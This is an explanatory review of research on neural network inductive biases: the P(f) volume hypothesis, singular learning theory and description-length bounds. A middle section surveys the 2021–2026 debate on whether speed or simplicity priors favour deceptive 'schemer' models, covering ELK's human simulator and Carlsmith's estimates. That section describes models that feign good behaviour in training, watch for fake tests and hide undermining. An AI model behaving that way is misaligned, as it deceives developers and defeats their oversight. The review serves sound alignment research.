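For the base network on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. In all six rows, it is much smaller with 300 images than with 30. It usually shrinks further between 300 and 600, but for the deeper network on MNIST it grows from 8.3 to 12.6. With SGD on small batches, the gap grows slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases. These increases may be noise, since gradient training results often varied by several points between runs.

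Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the volume effect becomes more important as data accumulate. This would reconcile the earlier studies. But the gap in accuracy between random sampling and gradient descent shrinks partly because both accuracies approach 100%. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two methods would agree with enough data.

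The restriction to binary weights also matters because weights of −1 or 1 give the networks a fixed weight norm, whereas training with real-valued weights can change the norm. Pakman and colleagues don't claim to model modern large-scale training.

They also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, because whether a typical network that fits the training data will generalize depends on the function to be learned. Such networks do not generalize on the parity of seven bits, where more training data lowered the accuracy of Mingard's random search on unseen rows.

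### How long networks remember their starting weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scale of the starting weights affected the trained network. The experiments used ResNets, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, on CIFAR10 images. The largest starting scale was 25 times the smallest.

A nine-layer network trained using SGD with a low learning rate (a small step size) and batches of 128 images had a test accuracy of 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% in both cases. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference. Adam and two related optimizers reduced the spread in test accuracy from about 26 percentage points to between 4 and 5. SGD with a higher learning rate and weight decay reduced it to 0.3 points. A standard,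 well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy.

P(f) probably can't explain the large spread under SGD. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so enlarging the starting weights barely changes what an untrained network computes. But it does change how SGD proceeds. If a layer's weights are 25 times as large, their gradients are 1/25 as large, so each step initially changes the weights by only 1/625 as much relative to their size.

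Das and colleagues attribute forgetting to accumulated regularization, not the number of epochs. For weight decay, the relevant quantity is its strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With a decay strength of 0.01 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, each step shrinks the weights by about one part in 10,000, apart from the effect of the data. After 10,000 steps, about 37% of the starting weights' contribution remains. For SGD noise, the relevant quantity is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, so large batches and low learning rates slow forgetting.

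A network can lose the influence of its starting scale and still keep the architecture's bias towards certain functions. Losing that influence also doesn't show that SGD samples from P_B, because weight decay adds a separate bias towards small weights. Das and colleagues describe a trained network's bias as the architecture's prior filtered by training. On this view, P(f) explains only part of the bias, and the training recipe determines how large that part is.

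### Large models

None of these experiments covers a large language model. The safest inference is that P(f) matters most where it differs enormously between functions, because training would need an equally large opposing bias to reverse their order. A difference of a few bits is much less informative. Peleg and Hein, and Das and colleagues, changed test accuracy substantially by altering the initialization scale while P(f) stayed the same or almost the same.

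Large models also violate the conditions of the Bayesian-sampler test. They usually don't fit all their training data, so they aren't draws from the set of perfect fits. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) illustrates this with small transformers trained to learn parities. More examples would help an ideal Bayesian learner on average, but with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could lower the transformers' final accuracy. Even their training accuracy stayed low on the largest data sets, so optimization speed was the limit.

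Developers also usually train a language model in several stages, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. The relevant prior for these later stages would be the distribution of functions near the pretrained weights, rather than the distribution for networks with random weights. None of the experiments on P(f) measured this distribution near the pretrained weights.

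Even a perfect match on a test set would leave some differences undetected. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 images from the same source as the training data. Two networks that behave differently only in rare situations would usually count as the same function.

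## Speed against simplicity in the debate on deceptive models, 2021–2026

When two networks differ only in rare situations, the most worrying case is that one is honest and the other is deceptive, meaning it behaves well in training in order to pursue another aim later. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one results from training depends on inductive bias.

A preference for simplicity may favour a deceptive model over an honest one. An honest model has to contain the goal its developers chose, which may take many bits to state. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well until training ends, and some of them may take very few bits to state. A preference for speed may instead favour the honest model. As *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) points out, deceptive programs have to use computation on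 deceptive planning. Both models have to do the task, but the deceptive one must also work out, on every input, that doing so serves its goal.

The balance between these considerations depends on whether and how the prior penalizes runtime. Suppose that the deceptive model is 50 bits shorter than the honest one but takes twice as long to run. The Solomonoff prior gives the deceptive model 2^50 times as much weight as the honest one. The Levin prior still gives it 2^49 times as much, because doubling the runtime adds only one bit. With a linear penalty of one bit per million steps, however, the honest model has more weight if the deceptive one takes more than 50 million additional steps.

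### Translating a model's knowledge or imitating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied a simpler case, in which neither candidate needs an aim of its own. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses a camera's recording so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake may look as good as one that keeps thieves out. The predictor must somehow represent the difference, or it couldn't predict the video so accurately.

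Developers can add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly:

- The direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond inside the predictor and puts them into human terms.
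- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that answer.

They disagree only when tampering would fool a person. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter that answers honestly in those cases too. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation where it fails, even an unlikely one. In their main test case, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities.

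A complexity penalty may favour the simulator over the translator if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, which seems more complex than specifying how each human concept corresponds to something in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size, while the translation has no obvious limit on its complexity. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a very long translation.

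Penalizing computing time looked more promising. The simulator must run the human model to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look the answer up. A large predictor is a problem here too, because a translator that has to consult many of the predictor's 10^13 variables could be slower than the simulator. However, the simulator can't reason perfectly about everything a person might see, so it must compute for longer to get more answers right. The translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, and a larger predictor has done more of it.

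This advantage exists only if the training questions are hard enough. If a fixed amount of human-style reasoning answers all of them, the simulator again needs less computation once the predictor is large enough. Extremely hard questions don't necessarily help, since both reporters might fail on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training data might avoid it.

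"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so the simulator would have to wait for it, while the translator could stop once the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. This penalty can fail if a robber first makes the camera show the diamond permanently and only later decides whether to steal it. A reporter can then save time by answering "yes" as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether the robber steals it.

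### Hubinger's doubts about runtime charges

Hubinger (2022) was more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Hubinger uses "speed prior" to cover penalties on circuit size, circuit depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output), and the runtime of Turing machines combined with program length. A strong enough runtime penalty favours a table of the training answers, because looking up an answer is faster than working it out. Preventing this requires a penalty on length too, but the prior may then favour the simulator over a translator that is faster but very long.

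Hubinger has similar doubts about using a runtime penalty against deception. The time an honest model saves may not make up for the extra bits it needs. A model with memory could also compute once what its developers want, store the result, and look it up later. Finally, a fast model may contain a search that finds simple and deceptive algorithms, as in Hubinger's earlier argument about the smallest circuits. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* agrees that penalties for length and for runtime can both select models that contain such a search, if the tasks are varied enough.

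Penalizing runtime can also make a model generalize badly. Hubinger's example is spheres bouncing in a box, where most of the collisions seen in training are between near neighbours. A short, general program checks every pair of spheres, while a faster, local program checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs, but perhaps only 5,000 neighbouring ones. Under the Levin prior, this hundredfold reduction in checks offsets less than seven bits of program length, so the prior still favours the general program if the local one takes seven more bits to specify. A prior that penalizes circuit size would strongly favour the local program, because every check makes the circuit larger. Hubinger notes that sufficiently varied training data would include collisions between other pairs and so rule out the local program.

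Another objection concerns double descent, a pattern in which test error peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows. Choosing the smallest network that fits would select one of the worst. But a commenter pointed out that these experiments vary the network's width, not its depth. The result is therefore stronger evidence against penalizing circuit size than against penalizing circuit depth. Hubinger also notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well.

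Penalizing only depth, however, gives large lookup tables a small penalty. A circuit can look up any of a million entries with a depth of around 20, because each additional layer doubles the number of entries it can distinguish. A commenter suggested also penalizing wire length, since a huge table takes up space and signals need time to cross it.

Hubinger concluded that more bias towards speed would probably increase safety, but might make models less capable. The best argument that such models could still be competitive is the human brain, which has a great deal of memory but performs each step slowly. If evolution favoured such a design, a penalty on serial steps is at least compatible with intelligence.

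### Circuit priors designed to favour honesty

Hubinger and Kate Woolverton still considered circuit size the most promising basis for solving ELK, and in March 2022 they proposed an additional term. A translator works only with a predictor that stores information in the expected places, while a human simulator works with almost any predictor. Christiano and colleagues had considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid that penalty by memorizing the right predictor and answering nonsense when attached to any other. Hubinger and Woolverton found that it could do so with even less computation by checking only the predictor's size.

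Their alternative, the circuit distillation prior, gives a reporter f approximately the cost

c(f) + c(M) − c(M′)

where c is circuit size, M is the actual predictor, and M′ is the smallest predictor with which f still answers the training questions correctly. The difference c(M) − c(M′) shows how much of the predictor the reporter doesn't use.

For example, suppose the predictor has 1,000 gates, 300 of which model people. The translator has 1,100 gates and needs the whole predictor, so it counts as 1,100 gates under the new prior. The simulator has 500 gates and needs only the 300 that model people, so it counts as 500 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,200. Circuit size alone favours the simulator, but the new prior favours the translator.

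A simulator can't lower its penalty by working only when certain gates of M are present, because each gate it checks takes at least one gate of its own and makes M′ only one gate larger. Checking the predictor's size doesn't help either, because very many circuits have the same size and the exact version of the prior counts the bits needed to single out M among all predictors that work with f.

A more efficient test might identify M from a few calculations without examining every gate. Hubinger and Woolverton thought such a test unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Their proposal improves the translator's odds but doesn't remove the original size problem. If the translator in the example needs 1,300 gates, the simulator wins again.

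Adam Jermyn's multigate priors instead penalize circuits with parts that training never uses. They count the combinations of values that each group of gates takes on the training data, and favour circuits with more combinations. A gate that controls whether the circuit deceives, but has the same value on every training input, would count against the circuit. Someone could still hide the decision across a larger group of gates. A circuit of 1,000 gates has about 8 × 10^12 groups of five, so checking larger groups quickly becomes impractical. The method also penalizes harmless duplicate gates, because their values always agree. Jermyn didn't think any version solved the basic problem.

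A different proposal addressed searches inside circuits by restricting each gate's output to one other gate, which turns the circuit into a formula. If separate tasks can't share intermediate results, a minimal formula should contain a minimal solution to each task. This argument is only an informal sketch, and the restriction makes some functions, such as parity, far larger than they would be as circuits.

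### Storing a goal or working it out

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that combining the two charges can favour honesty. It compares three simplified programs that share the same planning method and knowledge of the world:

| Program | What it must store | Additional work on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | the training goal | none |
| Deceptive, with a test for deployment | the training goal, a private goal and the test | running the test |
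| Deceptive, without a stored training goal | a private goal | working out that it should behave well, and how |

A deceptive program that behaves well until it detects a trigger, such as the factors of a particular very large number, is both longer and slower than the honest program, so a penalty on either length or running time disfavours it. A deceptive program that stores only a private goal can be shorter than the honest program, but it is slower. Whether its shorter length outweighs its slower speed depends on how many extra steps are penalised as much as one extra bit of length.

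The post suggests that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than finding it again, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. Levin's search gives a way to check this. Finding a 1,000-bit goal without hints takes about 2^1,000 steps, which adds a penalty of 1,000 bits under the Levin prior, the same as storing the goal. But if a deceptive model could use hints from its situation to infer the training goal in 2^40 steps, the inference would add at most about 40 bits, far less than storing the goal.

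An honest model could use the same inference, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of deception. The honest model would need to store only an instruction to find out what the task requires and do it, not all 1,000 bits. In a discussion of the post, its author argued that this instruction is simpler than wanting something else and finding out what the task requires as a means to that end. A commenter replied that some private goals might be shorter still. On this view, the simplicity advantage is the difference in length between two instructions, which could be small, and the honest model also skips the reasoning that a deceptive model needs to get from its private goal to good behaviour.

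To strengthen the runtime penalty in practice, the post suggests running a network for only a few repetitions per action and allowing more only if it can't otherwise learn the task. This would work less well if a model's memory lasted from one task to the next, since the model could spread its deceptive reasoning over all of them. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acquires its private goal early in training and learns to protect it later. Another commenter objected that the three programs share a ready-made planner into which any goal can be inserted, and doubted that gradient descent would learn one.

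### Carlsmith's estimates

In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of the two effects. He uses "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. One is the length of a program that does the same thing as the network, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. The other is the number of parameters the network uses, which Carlsmith prefers because training has a limited number to work with.

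Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the model. A schemer can't save even that much, because it needs to understand honesty to appear honest. It can save parameters only in specifying which concept to use as its goal.

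Carlsmith compares how many bits it takes to point to different concepts that the model already has. If there are 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer whose goal has a very short address needs at most about 50 fewer parameters than a model whose goal has an average address. Carlsmith doubts that real networks store goals as addresses, so the estimate only illustrates that the difference could be tiny.

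The simplicity argument also has an odd implication. If training strongly favours the shortest goal regardless of the path training takes, it could produce a model with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. One could reply that concepts important in training are easier to use as goals, but that would make the developers' intended goal easier to use as well.

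On the other side, Carlsmith lists the reasoning a schemer needs. It has to decide to perform well in training and keep checking whether it is time to stop. It may also try to undermine its developers before then, which would require hiding what it does. Deciding to perform well might be easy, but a model that developers repeatedly test with fake opportunities could need a lot of reasoning to recognize a real one.

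Carlsmith assumes that in a feed-forward network with fewer than 10,000 serial steps, a schemer's decision to perform well takes at least ten steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. This is a thousand times the 0.0001% of parameters that a simpler goal might save, so Carlsmith thinks the extra computation probably counts against scheming more than simplicity counts in its favor. But both effects are small enough that other features of training could easily outweigh them. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

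Comparing these percentages assumes that losing 1% of the steps hurts about as much as losing 1% of the parameters. This is reasonable if each resource matters only because it helps the model perform well. The comparison gives a very different answer from the Levin prior, which penalizes taking 0.1% longer by only 0.0014 bits. Under that prior, a 50-bit saving would give the schemer about 10^15 times the weight of the honest model.

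If SGD samples functions according to P(f), a few dozen bits could therefore matter a great deal. But the reasoning needed for scheming must also be in the weights. If it needs even 100 parameters that the honest model could leave free, at one bit each, it would add 100 bits, more than the 50-bit saving. It could add far fewer if a capable model already uses the same reasoning for ordinary tasks, as it might. The number of weights needed for deceptive reasoning thus matters at least as much as the number of steps, and nobody in this debate has measured how many weights it needs.

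### Counting goals in a network of fixed size

A related argument for expecting schemers doesn't involve simplicity. Many goals could lead a model to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well for its own sake. If each goal is equally likely, most models that do well in training would be schemers. Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

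Counting functions gives bad predictions in cases researchers have measured. Once 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-bit function are fixed, 2^64 functions still fit, and almost all of them are wrong on roughly half of the remaining rows. Trained networks do much better than that on simple targets because P(f) is far from uniform. So the number of possible schemers is uninformative without some estimate of how likely each one is.

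Carlsmith had made a similar point. He doesn't endorse the version of the argument that treats all goals as equally likely, but gives some weight to a looser version, in which the many ways of producing a schemer are a reason not to dismiss the possibility. Defenders of counting arguments also replied that they usually count bits or parameters instead of functions. Their critics regarded this as a simplicity argument.

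In the discussion that followed, the critics' objection applied to all the ideal priors, because deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and runtime are fixed, so it never compares programs of different lengths or speeds. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, and that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

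Hubinger's answer is somewhat persuasive for program length. Among 20-bit programs, those that use only the first 8 bits are still the most numerous, so a preference for short programs survives the restriction. But this is because the machine ignores the remaining bits. The preference doesn't necessarily carry over to networks, where spare neurons with random weights can change the output. This is one reason the function that returns its first input bit was so rare in Mingard's discrete network.

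Fixing the network's size supports the speed argument even less. A feed-forward network of a given size takes the same time to run whatever its weights are, so a deceptive function is no slower than an honest one. The deceptive function's extra reasoning affects P(f) only by requiring particular weights. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* likewise thought that the most important prior for networks is their probability under random initialization, and that intuitions about programs are usually a poor guide to it.

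### Serial steps in one pass and in written reasoning

A feed-forward network doesn't penalize each step, but it limits the number of steps because each layer can perform only a few operations in sequence. A plan that needs more steps than the layers allow can't be completed in a single pass. Ten steps out of 10,000 would easily fit, and they might not delay the task, because a wide network can carry out other calculations at the same time. A schemer that had to search through many possible traps before every answer could come much closer to the limit.

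Davidovich and Ringel's 2026 bound on infinitely wide transformers doesn't exclude deception either. It limits computation to growing roughly as the cube of the input length. Deceptive reasoning that adds a fixed number of steps to every computation doesn't change this growth rate. Deceptive reasoning would exceed the bound only if the number of steps it added grew faster than the bound allows.

Models that write out their intermediate reasoning and read it back avoid the limit on serial steps in a single pass, as Fortnow noted in 2026. If each pass allows 10,000 serial steps, writing 1,000 words or word fragments allows up to ten million. Ten steps of deceptive reasoning would then use 0.0001% of the available computation, a thousandth of the share in Carlsmith's example. The model could also write down its conclusion that it should behave well and reuse it instead of deriving it again in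 every pass.

Developers can also use a model's written reasoning to put deception at a disadvantage. They can limit its length, so that deceptive planning leaves less room for the task, or penalize every word, which amounts to a linear runtime penalty. Carlsmith also suggests making models plan in text that people can read instead of through internal processes. But a model under a tight limit may also perform worse on difficult tasks, and some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

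## Parameter volume as description length, 2022–2026

Arguments about deceptive models often compare bits of program length with numbers of weights, which are different units. The share of weight space that a function occupies can connect them. If a fraction 2^(-500) of the allowed weight settings computes a function, that function has a description length of 500 bits.

For example, suppose that a network computes a function only when 100 of its weights each lie within a particular 1/32 of their range, and that the other weights make no difference. Each of the 100 weights adds log2 32 = 5 bits to the function's description length, for a total of 500 bits. The total is the same whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion, because the other weights add nothing.

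### Spare weights and dead code

Spare weights resemble the unused bits in Bushnaq's 20-bit programs. Those bits favoured short programs without any explicit penalty for length. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* examines whether Solomonoff's prior favours short programs twice by adding such a penalty.

A commenter objected that anyone can add dead code, which never runs, to a long program as well as to a short one. If programs have no maximum length, this doesn't change the odds between the two, so the Solomonoff prior counts simplicity only once.

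In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, Lucius proposes that simple functions fill exponentially more of a network's weight space than complex ones, so a uniform prior over weights favours them. Dmitry objects that SGD doesn't sample functions by volume, because it needs a path of gradual improvements from its starting weights.

In their example, each label is the XOR of an unknown subset of the inputs. With 64 inputs there are 2^64 subsets, but linear algebra can usually identify the right one from a few more than 64 random examples. SGD struggles with this task even though a solution exists.

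### The learning coefficient

Most networks return real numbers, such as probabilities. The weights that reproduce one such function exactly usually have zero volume, so measuring their cost requires some tolerance ε. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the law as

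V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best, c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Apart from the logarithmic factor, each halving of ε adds λ bits to the description length.

In the simplest models, which statisticians call regular, moving any of the d weights away from its best value raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change. Each weight must then stay within about √ε of its best value, so the volume shrinks as (√ε)^d and λ = d/2.

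Neural networks are singular, because many weight settings compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can have any value. These symmetries and unused weights create continuous sets of equally good weights, so λ can be much smaller than d/2. Swapping two neurons also preserves the function, but it produces a separate copy of the same region, which multiplies the volume without affecting λ.

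A model with two weights shows the difference. Let f(x) = w1 × w2 × x, draw both weights uniformly between −1 and 1, and measure the loss by the squared error in the product w1 × w2. If the right function is zero, the best weights form a cross, on which w1 = 0 or w2 = 0. The near-optimal weights satisfy |w1 × w2| ≤ √ε, and their share of the square is

√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the right function is x/4, the best weights form smooth curves instead, and the share is about 1.39 × √ε. For comparison, a regular model in which both weights must be zero has a loss of w1² + w2² and a share of πε/4. In bits, the three cases cost:

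| Condition on the weights | λ | m | ε = 10^(-6) | ε = 10^(-12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 × w2 = 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| w1 × w2 = 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| w1 = 0 and w2 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 20.3 | 40.2 |

Making the tolerance a million times smaller, which takes about 20 halvings, adds about 20 bits in the regular model and 10 bits for a product of 1/4, as expected from their values of λ. For a product of zero it adds only 9 bits, because of the logarithmic factor.

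The learning coefficient also appears in Watanabe's free-energy formula. The free energy F is the total loss of a Bayesian learner over n examples, and for large n

F ≈ n × L + λ ln n

where L is the average loss of the best weights. The second term arises because n examples count strongly against weights whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n. The remaining share of weight space is about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ ln n.

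A Bayesian learner compares regions of weight space by this total. Suppose one region has a loss 0.001 lower per example than another, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. After n examples, the lower loss improves its total by 0.001 × n and the higher coefficient worsens it by 10 ln n, so the learner prefers the less accurate region until it has seen about 117,000 examples, and the more accurate one after that. The estimate ignores the constant terms in the formula, which could move the threshold considerably.

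### Description length for singular models

Classical work on MDL assumes a regular model, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version that does. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both know the network's architecture. The sender first states which distribution to use, choosing from a finite list, and then encodes the data with it. The code for a distribution has a length of

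log2 (total volume of weights / volume of weights that approximate the distribution)

so a distribution gets a short code if many weight settings come close to it.

The list has to be fine enough for the data but no finer. A tolerance of ε costs up to about ε more bits per example, or nε in all, while a smaller tolerance makes the first part of the message longer. The best choice is roughly ε = 1/n. The whole message then exceeds the shortest possible code for the data by

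λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. For a million examples, a regular model with 1,000 weights has a leading term of about 10,000 bits. A singular model with λ = 50 has one of about 1,000 bits, however many weights it has. The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly.

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether the learning coefficient predicts how far one can compress a real network. They used models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded every weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

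Estimating λ is harder because nobody knows its true value for a large transformer. The researchers took noisy training steps that kept the weights close to the trained ones and measured how much the loss rose on average. The rise is small if the loss is flat in many directions around the trained weights, which indicates a low λ.

Over a large range of checkpoints, the required number of values rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both increased during training, so later checkpoints were harder to compress. The fit left out some checkpoints. The theory also predicts a slightly different relationship, between λ and the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values. Over a narrow range, both relationships can look linear.

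The prediction is informal. It treats a set of rounded weights as good enough if a small cube around the trained weights has no more volume than the near-optimal region. But a region shaped like the cross in the two-weight example can have more volume than the cube and still be too thin to contain it. Rounding weights and adding noise to them both test how sensitive the loss is to small changes, so some agreement between the two was likely. The experiment supports the estimates of λ as a measure of that sensitivity, but it doesn't measure the total volume of all the weights that compute a function, which P(f) requires.

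Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, address the volume more directly and also connect it with MDL. They judge similarity to the trained network by expected KL divergence instead of training loss. Expected KL divergence is the average additional loss from using one network's probabilities in place of the other's. Two networks can have the same training loss while making mistakes on different examples, so a measure based on loss would treat them as equally good even though their outputs differ.

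Any such estimate is sensitive to small errors in a large network. With a million weights, overestimating the width of the region by 1% in every direction changes the result by more than 14,000 bits. A region around one trained network also omits the copies with reordered neurons. A single hidden layer of 40 neurons has 40! orderings, and counting them could reduce the description length of its function by 159 bits. The number of copies often cancels out in comparisons within one architecture.

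### A preference for error correction

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who led the work on compressibility, had argued earlier that this kind of simplicity differs from shortness. His paper *Simple versus short* (2024) considers a universal Turing machine that sometimes misreads its program. Each symbol of the program has its own probability of error, and these probabilities correspond to a network's weights. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

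If the machine never uses a symbol, misreading it does no harm, so the symbol adds nothing to λ. A Bayesian learner therefore tends to prefer short programs here too. A binary symbol that the machine does use adds at most 1/2, and can add less if the program can recover from errors.

Suppose that the machine reads a symbol once, and that misreading it makes the output wrong. Let p be the probability of a misreading. Murfet measures the loss by the squared error in the output probabilities, so it is of order p², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. Now suppose that the program reads the symbol three times and follows the majority. The output is wrong only if at least two readings are, which has probability

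3p² − 2p³

The loss is then of order p⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4. Keeping the output error below one in 10,000 requires p < 0.0001 in the first program but only p < 0.0058 in the second. These ranges take 13.3 and 7.4 bits to specify. Murfet's general result is that a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program tolerates s errors in reading it, which gives a looser limit of 1/3 here.

The simplest way to correct errors is to run a whole program several times and take a majority vote. For a program of 100 symbols, three runs would reduce the volume-based description length of those symbols by about 585 bits at the same tolerance, minus the bits needed for the voting instructions. The Levin prior would add 1.6 bits for the tripled runtime, plus the length of those instructions. A preference for large volumes can therefore favour a longer, slower program.

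Nobody knows whether training gives networks this preference. Murfet suggests looking for evidence in backup heads, parts of a transformer that take over when another part fails. He also speculates that an agent could correct errors by controlling its environment, so that its own decisions need less precision. That would connect this kind of simplicity with goal-directed behaviour, but the calculation for Turing machines doesn't establish such a connection.

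The post grew into a paper, *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025), which develops a correspondence between the internal structure of a Turing machine and the shape of the loss around its code. The paper again places ordinary programs in a continuous space of noisy programs, and relates the combinations of errors that affect the output to the terms of a Taylor series for the loss. The loss can have different shapes around two algorithms with identical outputs, so a Bayesian learner can favour one over the other. Similarly, in a network, the parameter volume near each mechanism would measure how much that mechanism contributes to P(f).

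### Bushnaq's error bound for networks

Singular learning theory normally assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. In September 2025, Bushnaq derived a bound without this assumption by adapting the argument for Solomonoff induction to networks.

The network receives an input and returns probabilities for a label of 0 or 1. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weights within a large cube, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each label. Choose any setting w* of the weights as a reference, and any tolerance ε. Let C(w*, ε, f) be the cost in bits of the region around the reference network's function:

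C(w*, ε, f) = −log2 (share of weights that match w* to within ε)

Here f is the architecture's map from weights to functions. Weights match w* if, for every possible input and both labels, their log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits.

The bound takes four steps:

1. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of N labels is the average, over all weights in the cube, of the probability that each network gives to it.
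2. Leave out every network that doesn't match w*. The remaining contribution can't be larger than the full average, because no probability is negative.
3. Each matching network gives every label at least 2^(-ε) times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives the whole sequence at least 2^(-Nε) times as much.
4. The matching networks make up a share of 2^(-C) of the cube. The learner's probability for the sequence is therefore at least 2^(-C − Nε) times that of w*.

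Taking negative logarithms gives

total loss of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε, f) + Nε + total loss of w*

This argument has the same form as the dominance argument for the Solomonoff prior, with a share of weight space in place of a program's prior probability. If the weights that match w* to within 0.001 bits per prediction fill 2^-500 of weight space, then over 100,000 predictions the learner's total log loss exceeds that of w* by at most 500 + 0.001 × 100,000 = 600 bits.

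The term Nε, which has no counterpart in Solomonoff's bound, is necessary because specifying a real-valued weight exactly could take infinitely many bits. Bushnaq asks whether C grows in proportion to log2(1/ε), as the corresponding term in singular learning theory does. If C were 50 × log2(1/ε), the best choice of ε would give an excess of about 594 bits over 100,000 predictions and 926 bits over ten million. The excess would keep growing with the logarithm of N, while Solomonoff's bound stays fixed.

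Bushnaq's condition must hold on every possible input, whereas singular learning theory requires near-optimal weights to be accurate only on average. A network that behaves very differently on one input in a billion can therefore qualify under singular learning theory but not under Bushnaq's condition. If the reference network predicts the labels perfectly, Bushnaq's region can't be larger than the corresponding region in singular learning theory, so C is at least as high as the value that region would give. (Bushnaq's post states the opposite at one point, apparently by mistake.) Restricting the set of possible inputs, for example to images below a certain brightness, can reduce C.

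A bound that holds for any inputs is relevant to models that behave well in training and badly later, but like Solomonoff's error bound, it does little to rule out a single important failure. It also applies to an average over all weights that agree with the data. Developers usually deploy one trained network, which might be one that later data would soon have removed from the average.

### Can networks replace programs?

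Bushnaq next asks how closely the prior over weights resembles a prior over programs. Real networks have limited time and memory, so the comparison uses a universal machine with similar limits. Bushnaq makes two conjectures, one for each direction of the comparison.

Under the first, the total loss of a learner using such a machine would exceed that of any network w* by at most C(w*, ε, f), plus the bits needed to describe the architecture to the machine, plus small terms for limited precision. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any desired precision.

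Under the second conjecture, a Bayesian learner using networks would do nearly as well as any program on the machine. Its excess loss would be at most the program's length, plus the bits needed to build the machine out of weights, plus Nε. If both conjectures held, switching from programs to networks would matter little more than switching from one programming language to another.

Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The bound applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and there is no reason to expect random polynomials to resemble random programs. An architecture that can't run a universal machine can't interpret its weights as a program.

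Recurrent networks and transformers that write out a chain of thought can simulate a time-bounded universal machine, and Bushnaq originally expected this to be enough. But the proof for transformers also requires that spare weights, like a program's unread bits, have no effect on the computation whatever their values, and Bushnaq found this hard to arrange.

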